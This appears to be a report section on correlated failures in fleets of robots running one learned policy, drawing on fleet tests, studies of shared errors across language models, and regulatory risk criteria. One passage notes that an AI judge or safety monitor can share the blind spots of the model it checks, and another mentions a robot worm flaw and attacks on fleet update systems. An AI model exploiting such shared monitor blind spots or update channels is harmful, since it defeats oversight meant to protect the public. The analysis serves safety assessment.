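### Which failures the robots shared

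In the table, the two test robots succeed and fail at nearly the same rate with every policy. The researchers tested 60 policies on both robots, including variants and policies trained with other methods. We calculate that the gap between the robots was statistically significant at the 5% level for only five of the 60, when chance alone would produce about three. Success rates ranged from under 1% to over 99% across policies, so the policy predicted a robot's success rate far better than which of the two robots was running it. Giving every robot the same version therefore correlates their failures.

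However, two robots of one model are a small sample, and results varied more between robots during training. Robots 3 and 4 mostly succeeded, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. Differences in calibration, lighting or how people reset the table might explain this. The robots could also have different versions of the policy at a given moment during training.

Breakdowns were mostly local. In just under seven hours of operation, the researchers recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Counting incidents that began within two minutes of each other as one event gives 19 events, or one every 22 minutes. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time to these faults, because the system restarted failed robots individually while the others kept working.

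Of the 30 incidents, only nine began with hardware, such as a joint, battery or sensor, while 19 began with computing or network problems and two with robots that were not ready. When a computer ran out of memory, robots 44 to 47 all stopped within two minutes. If all the incidents had been independent, about four would have begun within two minutes of the previous one, but 11 did. So even some ordinary breakdowns had a common cause. No fault stopped the whole fleet, but one day is too short to show how often the data centre or its connection might fail.

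### Would another copy fail in the same scene?

We cannot infer from equal success rates whether two robots would fail at the same moment. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of attempts. If every scene is equally difficult, a second copy placed in a scene where the first has just failed also has a 2% chance of failing. But if the policy fails only in the 4% of scenes that are difficult, and in half of its attempts at those, the second copy has a 50% chance. If a thousand robots all met a difficult scene at once, about 500 would fail, instead of 20. Both policies would get the same score in a test like the one above. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same variation in difficulty makes separately written programs fail together.

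A laboratory could measure the chance that two copies fail together by restoring the scene after each failure and letting other copies try it many times. The experiment with 96 robots offers only indirect evidence. The researchers describe inserting the charger plug into a socket as the most error-prone step of the phone-charging task. Their training method also depends on one robot's failures resembling situations that other robots have met. When they switched off the search for similar moments, success at phone packaging with 16 robots fell from 86.7% to 64.2%. This suggests the robots had difficulty with recurring situations, but it does not show how likely two copies are to fail together.

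Unfamiliar scenes are a likely trigger of failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that failures tend to follow several consecutive unfamiliar observations combined with high uncertainty about what to do. Their alarm requires both signs, because a policy can often handle a new scene and can be briefly uncertain even when it later succeeds. In five simulated and real environments, the alarm predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. However, if a supplier changed its packaging in every warehouse on the same day, thousands of robots might raise the alarm together. If their operator had programmed them to stop when that happened, the result would be a stoppage like the one in San Francisco.

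Randomness makes copies of a policy behave less alike. Römer and colleagues point out that many current policies can produce very different actions from the same observation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Research on language models suggests that these differences grow during long tasks. Anthropic reported on its alignment research blog that a model's failures vary more across repeated runs the longer it reasons or the more actions it takes. Robots packing a phone might likewise fail at different steps, but copies have less time to diverge during a quick reaction such as braking.

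### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Much of the evidence on whether *different* models make the same mistakes comes from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them, looking at the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Both chose the same wrong answer | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
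|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture, but neither effect was large. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about seven percentage points and a shared architecture about eight. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Buying from a different company therefore protects against shared errors less than one might expect, especially among the most accurate models.

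A buyer may also be unable to tell which models are related. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

These percentages describe what two models answer when both are wrong, but a regulator also needs to know how often both are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, gives a better idea of that. All 15 models it tested were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003%. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

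Some joint errors may come from mistakes in the test. In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on some of those every model chose the same wrong answer. A wrong entry in the answer key would produce the same pattern, but it would not explain why related models agree more often than unrelated ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the consequences for job applicants. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. With 20 employers and independent random ratings, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used ratings from a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models presumably agreed partly because some applicants were a poor match, so not all of this was shared error. But an applicant whom one model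 had wrongly rejected could not count on the other 19 employers to correct the mistake.

### Robots built on the same base model

Robot makers that start from the same base model can share errors in a similar way. A company can take a model such as π0, train it further on its own machines and sell the result under its own name. The weights then differ between companies, so by the definition used here their robots belong to different fleets. But a weakness in the base model can remain in all of them if no company's training data corrects it. A regulator who assessed each maker separately would miss this shared weakness, just as a threshold on fleet size would miss a cloud service that several small companies share.

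The figures for language models do not transfer directly to robots. A multiple-choice question has a handful of wrong answers and every model reads the same text, whereas robots have different cameras, arms and surroundings. Robots also get feedback that can help them correct mistakes. In the phone-packaging test, a robot that closed its gripper on nothing could try again, and the attempt ended only after three misses in a row. Such corrections make it less likely that robots with the same weakness will fail together.

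Robots can also fail together without making the same error. If one robot turns left into a person and another turns right into a person, a comparison of their actions would show disagreement, even though both robots hurt someone. The language-model results are best read as evidence against assuming that robots from different makers fail independently, but they do not provide a beta factor for robots.

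The same caution applies to a second AI model that checks the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people may take such agreement as confirmation when the models merely share a blind spot. A robot's safety monitor might likewise miss the same person the policy missed. A simple force limiter with no learned model avoids this problem.

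### Shared security flaws

An attacker who knows of a shared fault can choose when to trigger it, so a fault that would otherwise have caused scattered accidents can make many robots fail at once. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw common to several Unitree humanoids and four-legged robots that could let one compromised robot infect others within wireless range. Past accidents are of little use for estimating the risk of such attacks, because attackers' decisions do not follow a stable frequency.

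An image altered to mislead one neural network often misleads others trained on similar data, so robots from different makers may be vulnerable to the same attack. Robots in a fleet also share an update system, and an attacker who controls it can change the behaviour of the whole fleet. Developers need that system to fix security flaws quickly, so they have to protect it rather than do without it.

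### Doubt that applies to every copy

Even if each robot's failures were random, all the copies would share the uncertainty about how good the policy is. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much a small doubt matters. Engineers might be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail as often as once in 1,000. The average failure rate, weighted by their confidence, would then be about one in 100,000 uses, which is 10,000 times the rate they claimed.

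For a fleet, that average combines two very different outcomes. If 10,000 robots each perform one task, the expected number of failures is 0.1. If each robot independently failed once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1 in 13 million. But if the engineers' claim is either right for every copy or wrong for every copy, that chance is about 1 in 100. A mistake in the safety assessment is therefore itself a common cause of failures, even when no single event triggers them.

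Because the copies are identical, experience with one is evidence about the others. If the 10,000 robots complete those tasks without a failure, the engineers can practically rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A single robot would need 10,000 tasks to provide the same evidence. Smaller failure rates take longer to rule out, so the worst-case estimate of risk falls slowly. Bishop and colleagues calculate that someone who starts out 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to justify an estimate of one in 10,000.

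### How far pooled experience goes

The same three researchers, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, had already studied how quickly good experience justifies a larger fleet in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). They start from the probability that a system has no dangerous fault at all. If that probability is 92%, any period without an accident justifies 95% confidence in five times as much further operation. An accident-free year with 1,000 robots would then justify another 5,000 robot-years, which a fleet of 10,000 would complete in six months. For a fleet that grows by the same number of machines every month, a year without accidents justifies only about another 1.45 years.

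The calculation requires a substantial chance that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled place such as a mine, but not for the complex software of a car on public roads. A hospital robot with a learned policy is probably more like the car.

The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, which limits what a large fleet's data can show in a short time. Ten thousand robots accumulate 10,000 robot-days in one day. This is good evidence about glass doors and stairs, which different robots encounter every day, but almost no evidence about a citywide power cut or a date that the software will mishandle next month. Pooling data across robots therefore helps least with faults that strike every robot at once, which cause the largest accidents.

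Evidence of safety can sometimes carry over to a new setting. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 500 scenarios without failure in one setting. This raises confidence in its safety in a second setting above the initial 80% before it has driven there. The example relies on the second setting being easier, with 9% of scenarios dangerous instead of 14%. A developer who moves robots from warehouses to crowded streets could not assume that the new setting is easier.

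Fleet averages can also hide local danger. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, gives an invented example of five vehicles that each drive 100 miles. One drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous conditions and has two accidents, which barely show in the fleet average. Popov proposes using the whole fleet's data to estimate the risk in each kind of condition, then weighting those estimates by where each vehicle drives. The manufacturer could then restrict the vehicles in dangerous conditions and leave the others in service.

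This works only if the records describe what went wrong. A monitor that tells a vehicle when to brake can fail by signalling needlessly or by not signalling when it should, but some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such logs can make software look dangerously more reliable than it is, even when the analyst tries to interpret them cautiously. A larger fleet would produce more records, but they would still lack this detail.

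### One correction for every copy

The greatest advantage of identical copies is that one correction can repair them all. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, derived a limit on how many accidents a set of faults can cause if engineers try to correct the software after every failure:

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

Here N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc is the chance that a failure causes an accident, and p_fix is the chance that engineers find and remove the fault after a failure. The formula assumes that the whole fleet stops while they do this. Fleet size does not appear in the formula because a larger fleet reaches the same failures sooner but does not have more of them.

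Bishop's example is an aircraft system that has one dangerous fault and is sold in quantities of ten a month. The fault causes a failure once in 10,000 hours, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and engineers have a one in ten chance of removing the fault each time.

| Response to a failure | Expected failures | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fleet until engineers have tried to correct the fault | 10 | 0.01 |
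| Keep operating during a three-month correction | 21 | 0.021 |
| Never correct the fault (first five years) | about 1,600 | about 1.6 |

Bishop acknowledges that the first users may face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument at the time.

The limit depends on having time to respond between failures. In the hypothetical fleet B, the shared fault kills ten people on average the first time it acts. Fixing it afterwards prevents only the next occurrence, expected about 1,000 years later. The formula also needs a value for N, which is unknown for a learned policy.

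Repairing a learned policy is also less certain than correcting a line of code, because engineers retrain the network on new examples, which can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. Practice with only four robots, for example, made the phone-packaging policy worse. Unless the developer can show that an update has made nothing worse, the old version's safety record is weak evidence about the new one.

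## A calculated case: setting a target for 10,000 robots

The imaginary fleets A and B can be used to compare possible safety targets. All their figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for any real robot. Each fleet has 10,000 robots and 0.01 expected deaths a year. In fleet A, each robot independently has a one in a million chance per year of killing one person. In fleet B, a shared fault acts once in 1,000 years, and the number of deaths X then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. (This is nearly identical to the binomial distribution used earlier.) Fleet B's F-N curve is therefore

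F(n) = 0.001 × P(X ≥ n), where P(X = k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

For each of the two criterion lines, the table gives the largest ratio of each fleet's curve to the line, so a fleet fails if its ratio is above 1. By law, the Dutch criterion applies only to accidents with ten or more deaths, but we extend its line down to one death so that it also covers fleet A.

| Test | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
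| British line, 0.01/n | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Dutch line, 0.001/n² | 10 | 54 |
| Expected disutility per year, a = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected disutility per year, a = 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| Expected disutility per year, a = 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Fleet B scores better against the British line, and fleet A scores better against the Dutch one. The British result is largely an artifact of the method. If the fault killed exactly ten people every time, fleet B would also score 1.0. It scores lower only because its death toll varies, so no single point on the curve reflects all the expected deaths. Fleet A's advantage under the Dutch line is real, because it comes from that line's steeper slope.

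With disutility n^a, fleet B is about 3.3 times worse than fleet A at a = 1.5. But the experiments on public preferences gave values of a from only 0.84 to 1.07, which would make fleet B between 30% better and 18% worse. A regulator who wants to treat fleet B much more strictly than fleet A therefore needs a reason other than those preferences.

### Lines drawn for fixed sites

Regulators designed both lines for sites such as chemical plants, so anyone applying them to a fleet has to decide which robots count as one site. Suppose the 10,000 robots work in 100 cities, with 100 robots in each.

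| What counts as one site | Fleet A, Dutch score | Fleet B, Dutch score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | 10 | 54 |
| The robots in one city | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| One robot | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If each city assessed only its own robots, all 100 would approve fleet B by a wide margin, although the fleet as a whole is 54 times over the line. The difference between the fleets would also disappear, because the robots in one city rarely kill more than one person even when the fault acts everywhere.

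Assessing each city separately has some merit, because its residents benefit from the robots and its emergency services have to deal with the accidents. But the developer releases a policy to all the cities in one decision, and only an assessment of the whole fleet shows the full risk of that decision. That would be hard to organise for a fleet that works in several countries, since no national regulator is responsible for all of it.

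### One event or ten accidents

Now suppose that fleet B's fault has a scattered trigger. Once in 1,000 years, the fault kills ten people in ten separate accidents over three months. An analyst who counts each accident separately gets an average of 0.01 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. The curve is then the same as fleet A's, or very close to it if an accident occasionally kills two.

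Counting deaths per accident instead of per cause raises fleet B's British score from 0.62 to 1.0 and lowers its Dutch score from 54 to 10. A developer would therefore prefer to count per cause under the British line and per accident under the Dutch one, so a regulator should choose the line and the counting rule together.

The main advantage of counting by accident is that it needs no theory about the cause. The police know on the same day how many people an accident has killed, whereas investigators may never find out why a learned policy made a mistake.

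However, an F-N curve gives only average frequencies, so counting by accident doesn't show that all ten deaths come within three months. One correction after the first death might have prevented the other nine. The FAA adds up the expected deaths from each unsafe condition for much the same reason. Counting by cause also gives the developer credit for stopping the fleet early, because a fault that kills two people before the halt counts as two deaths instead of ten.

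It is difficult to decide what counts as one cause. Every action of a learned policy comes from the same weights, so in a sense every death has the same cause, including the independent ones in fleet A. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out a similar problem with penalty points on a driving licence, since thousands of cars have in essence the same driver. A workable rule might be to count two deaths together if one correction, made after the first, would probably have prevented the second. Investigators would still disagree about some cases, but the developer could test their claims by retraining the policy.

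### What testing can show

Fleet B could meet the Dutch line at its current size if the shared fault caused an event less than once in about 54,000 years. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, because it would take 162,000 years without an event to establish it with 95% confidence. A fault that causes events at random once in 54,000 years on average has a 5% chance of causing none in 162,000 years. One year without an event shows, with the same confidence, only that such events happen less than about three times a year.

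Using more robots would not provide this evidence sooner if the trigger reaches all of them at once, although the usual calculations for cars treat every mile as separate evidence. Bishop and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that a car model must be driven 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. If 10,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover that distance in under seven months, but this would provide no evidence about whether a particular date in the eighth month would make them all fail.

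Evidence from before the test can reduce the distance required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method in which engineers state only how confident they are that the system meets a demanding design goal. The method assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with that statement. If engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than an average driver, 69 million miles are enough, because the test only has to reduce their doubt from 10% to 5%.

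The same starting confidence would reduce the 162,000 years for fleet B's fault to about 41,000. Zhao and colleagues also assume that each mile is independent of every other, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

### Putting fewer robots at risk

A developer can also meet the line by reducing the number of robots that run the faulty version. In the next table, the fault is still assumed to act once in 1,000 years, and each affected robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone.

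| Robots with the fault | Average deaths when it acts | British score | Dutch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.62 | 54 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.29 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.095 |

With 100 robots, the fault kills 0.1 people on average and the fleet easily passes both tests. The largest fleet that meets the extended Dutch line has about 960 robots. A regulator can check how many robots have received a version, because the developer knows the exact number, but nobody can check whether the fault is really rarer than once in 54,000 years.

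However, 100 robots do only a hundredth of the work. The owner could run other policies on the remaining 9,900, but policies built on the same base model may have the same fault. Making each malfunction less dangerous would often be better. If a force limiter reduced the chance of a death per affected robot from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, all 10,000 could stay in service and the fault would still kill 0.1 people on average.

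### When a staged rollout misses the fault

A staged rollout temporarily limits exposure so that any fault might appear before the whole fleet has it. Suppose a developer runs a new version on 100 robots for 30 days, or 3,000 robot-days, and then releases it to all 10,000. Whether the fault appears in the trial depends on how often robots encounter the conditions that trigger it.

| Average time between triggers | Chance that the trial reveals the fault | Average wait after full release |
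|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robot-days | 95% | 2.4 hours |
| 10,000 robot-days | 26% | 1 day |
| 100,000 robot-days | 3% | 10 days |
| A fixed date 11 months away | 0% | 10 months |

The trial catches common faults, which would otherwise appear within hours of the full release. It will probably miss a fault that occurs in each robot once every 100,000 days on average, although the full fleet will have that fault about three times a month. It cannot catch a fault triggered by a date after the trial ends, however many robots take part. Developers can look for some of these date faults by setting the clocks of test robots forward, but they can't as easily reproduce a citywide power cut or a severe solar storm on the road.

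Some problems arise only in a large fleet. A trial with 100 cars would not have revealed the backlog of requests for remote help that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

The developer must also notice the malfunctions. When fleet B's fault acts in 100 robots, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. If the developer investigates only deaths, it will probably release the faulty version to everyone.

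### Averages per hour and per kilometre

A footnote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives one death in 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable service.

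The JRC, the Commission's research service, says in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated EU road accident data. It describes the figure as an example and notes that the data do not show how safely a careful and competent driver would perform. The manufacturer estimates the remaining risk in each kind of scenario, combines the results and compares the total with the threshold. The JRC warns that simply adding these risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

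If each of our 10,000 robots works 4,000 hours a year, the indicative figure would allow the fleet four deaths a year. That is 400 times the expected toll of either fleet, so both pass easily. Because the figure limits only the average, it would allow four separate accidents every year or one event per century that kills 400 people. The allowance also grows with the fleet, so 100,000 robots would be allowed 40 deaths a year. The Commission intended the figure for road vehicles, and a regulator of robots would probably choose a stricter one, but the limit would still apply only to the average and still grow with the fleet.

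EU law has also limited exposure directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme that caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. In March 2026 the Commission began lifting the cap, first for cars that park themselves at very low speed, and added technical requirements for those cars.

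The limit leaves two gaps in protection against shared faults. It applies per year, so a type could reach 7,500 vehicles after five years. It also applies to each type separately, so several types with the same driving software could together form a much larger fleet. A limit on the number of vehicles running one software version would close both gaps.

Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, propose limits that become stricter as automated vehicles become more common. They derive separate requirements for users, other road users and society, based on data from German motorways. For somebody who does not use an automated vehicle, the new risk should stay below 1 in 4 million per year. This leads to

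permitted fatal accidents per km = 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ / µ,

where µ is the share of vehicles that are automated. If the share doubles, the permitted rate per kilometre halves. Up to about 1.6 million automated vehicles in Germany, the requirement for users is stricter, and beyond that number the one for other road users is. Junietz and colleagues name systematic software failures and cyber-attacks among the new risks that other road users might refuse to accept.

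Under this formula, the total risk does not grow with the number of vehicles, whereas it would under a fixed rate per hour. But the formula limits only an average. With either of our fleets, each person's risk is 1 in 100 million per year, which is 1/25 of the limit.

The requirement for society comes closer to detecting a shared fault. Junietz and colleagues would initially let the total accident rate rise one standard deviation above its recent trend, or by about 23 fatal accidents a year. A fault that caused 100 fatal crashes in one evening would far exceed that limit. But they apply the limit to the expected rate, and if such a fault occurred once a century, it would add only one fatal crash a year.

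They also suggest limiting early vehicle sales, because nobody can prove beforehand that the vehicles are safe enough. They cite aviation, where each new generation of airliners initially had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing ones but became the safest within five to ten years. Limiting early sales would reduce the harm during that period, but it would also slow learning, since fewer vehicles would provide less experience to learn from.

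### Several limits at once

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that no single average can show that an automated vehicle is safe enough. They propose six criteria, all of which a vehicle must meet. It should be at least as safe overall as human drivers in comparable conditions and should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. It should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. The manufacturer should also follow industry safety standards, satisfy regulators about each hazard, and address ethical concerns.

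No criterion on this list is specific to shared faults. Koopman and Widen discuss them as a reason to distrust early accident statistics, since a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. A second article, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), defines risk to explicitly include correlated losses, and its examples of safety constraints include limits on exposure to particular patterns of risk. A regulator could therefore add a limit on shared events to the requirement that the fleet be safer than people on average. Fleets A and B would both meet the average requirement, but the extra limit could distinguish between them. Koopman and Widen do not propose a number for this limit.

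Koopman insists that a good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another. This rule stops a company from using an excellent average to excuse a dangerous shared fault, but it could also keep a life-saving fleet out of service. Suppose people now do the same work with machines that kill one person every ten years. Over 1,000 years, those machines would kill about 100 people, one at a time, whereas fleet B would kill about ten in a single event. Rejecting fleet B would therefore lead to about 90 more deaths.

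With disutility n^a, the 100 separate deaths count as 100 for any value of a. Fleet B's event counts as 10 at a = 1, 33 at a = 1.5 and 110 at a = 2. Rejecting fleet B makes sense only if a is close to 2, far above the values from the experiments. Koopman accepts that meeting every constraint may save somewhat fewer lives at first, because he believes the public will not accept the technology otherwise. A limit on shared events would be better used to restrict how many robots run one version, or how much force they can use, than to ban the fleet altogether.

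### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

A regulator could use Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's rule instead of a fixed limit. Under this rule, operation without a mishap can justify five times as much further operation.

In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Because of the sudden growth, it can be 95% confident of having no mishap for only the next ten months. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, this period never falls below 15.4 months during the expansion. After a single mishap at any stage, the company can no longer have this confidence and has to reconsider.

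The rule permits our fleet to grow very fast. Suppose 100 robots work for a month without a mishap. The developer may then run 500 robots in the second month. That brings the total to 600 robot-months, enough to allow 3,000 robots in the third month. The total is then 3,600 robot-months, enough to allow 18,000 robots in the fourth. All 10,000 robots could therefore be at work in the fourth month, when the policy has been used in only one season.

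That pace may be reasonable for faults that robots encounter independently, as Bishop and colleagues assume, but it is far too fast for a fault triggered by a date or a rare storm. The method also estimates the chance of having any mishap, so its estimate is the same whether the mishap would kill one person or ten. A developer could fix both problems by requiring a minimum calendar time before each expansion and lengthening it as the number of people at risk grows.

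### The parts of a target

A target for fleet-wide faults could combine four limits, each of which covers a weakness in the others. The numbers below are only illustrations.

A per-robot rate would control ordinary accidents. If the limit were one death per million robot-years, fleets A and B would both just meet it. The total number of deaths permitted would grow with the fleet, which is reasonable as long as the robots' benefits grow too.

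A limit on shared events would apply to the whole fleet and would not change with its size. For accidents with ten or more deaths, the British line allows one in 1,000 years and the Dutch line one in 100,000. A regulator could set the limit midway between them on a logarithmic scale, at one event with ten or more deaths from a shared cause in 10,000 years. Fleet B has such an event about once in 1,800 years, which would be 5.4 times the limit.

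The developer might then claim that the fault is much rarer than once in 1,000 years. A cap on reliability claims, like the one for reactor software, would keep the regulator from relying on a claim that nobody can check. The table below shows how many robots could run one version under the limit on shared events, depending on how rare the regulator is willing to assume the fault is.

| Assumed frequency of the fault | Robots allowed, if 1 in 1,000 affected robots kills someone | Robots allowed, if 1 in 10,000 does |
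|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Once in 100 years | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 6,200 | 62,000 |

Making the fault 100 times rarer only about doubles the permitted fleet, whereas making each malfunction ten times less deadly allows ten times as many robots. Testing can hardly establish how often the fault occurs, but engineers can measure how hard a robot can hit someone. A regulator could therefore refuse to credit any claim that the fault is rarer than once in 100 years, without much effect on a developer who makes the robots less dangerous.

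This depends on the death toll staying fairly close to its average. If the fault is equally likely to act in a busy hour or a quiet one, and is 19 times as deadly in the busy hour, a fleet of 4,100 robots would exceed the limit by a factor of about 13. The calculation should therefore use the number of people near the robots at the busiest time.

The last part is a limit on exposure before a halt, measured in robot-days. If a scattered fault would kill ten people in three months across 10,000 robots, it causes one death per 91,000 robot-days. To keep the average number of deaths after the first below 0.1, the operator would have to stop the robots within 9,100 robot-days. That gives a fleet of 10,000 about 22 hours to recognise the fault and halt safely, and a fleet of 1,000 about nine days. When a fault acts in every robot within the same minute, no halt can come in time, so the exposure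 is the total number of robots running the version.
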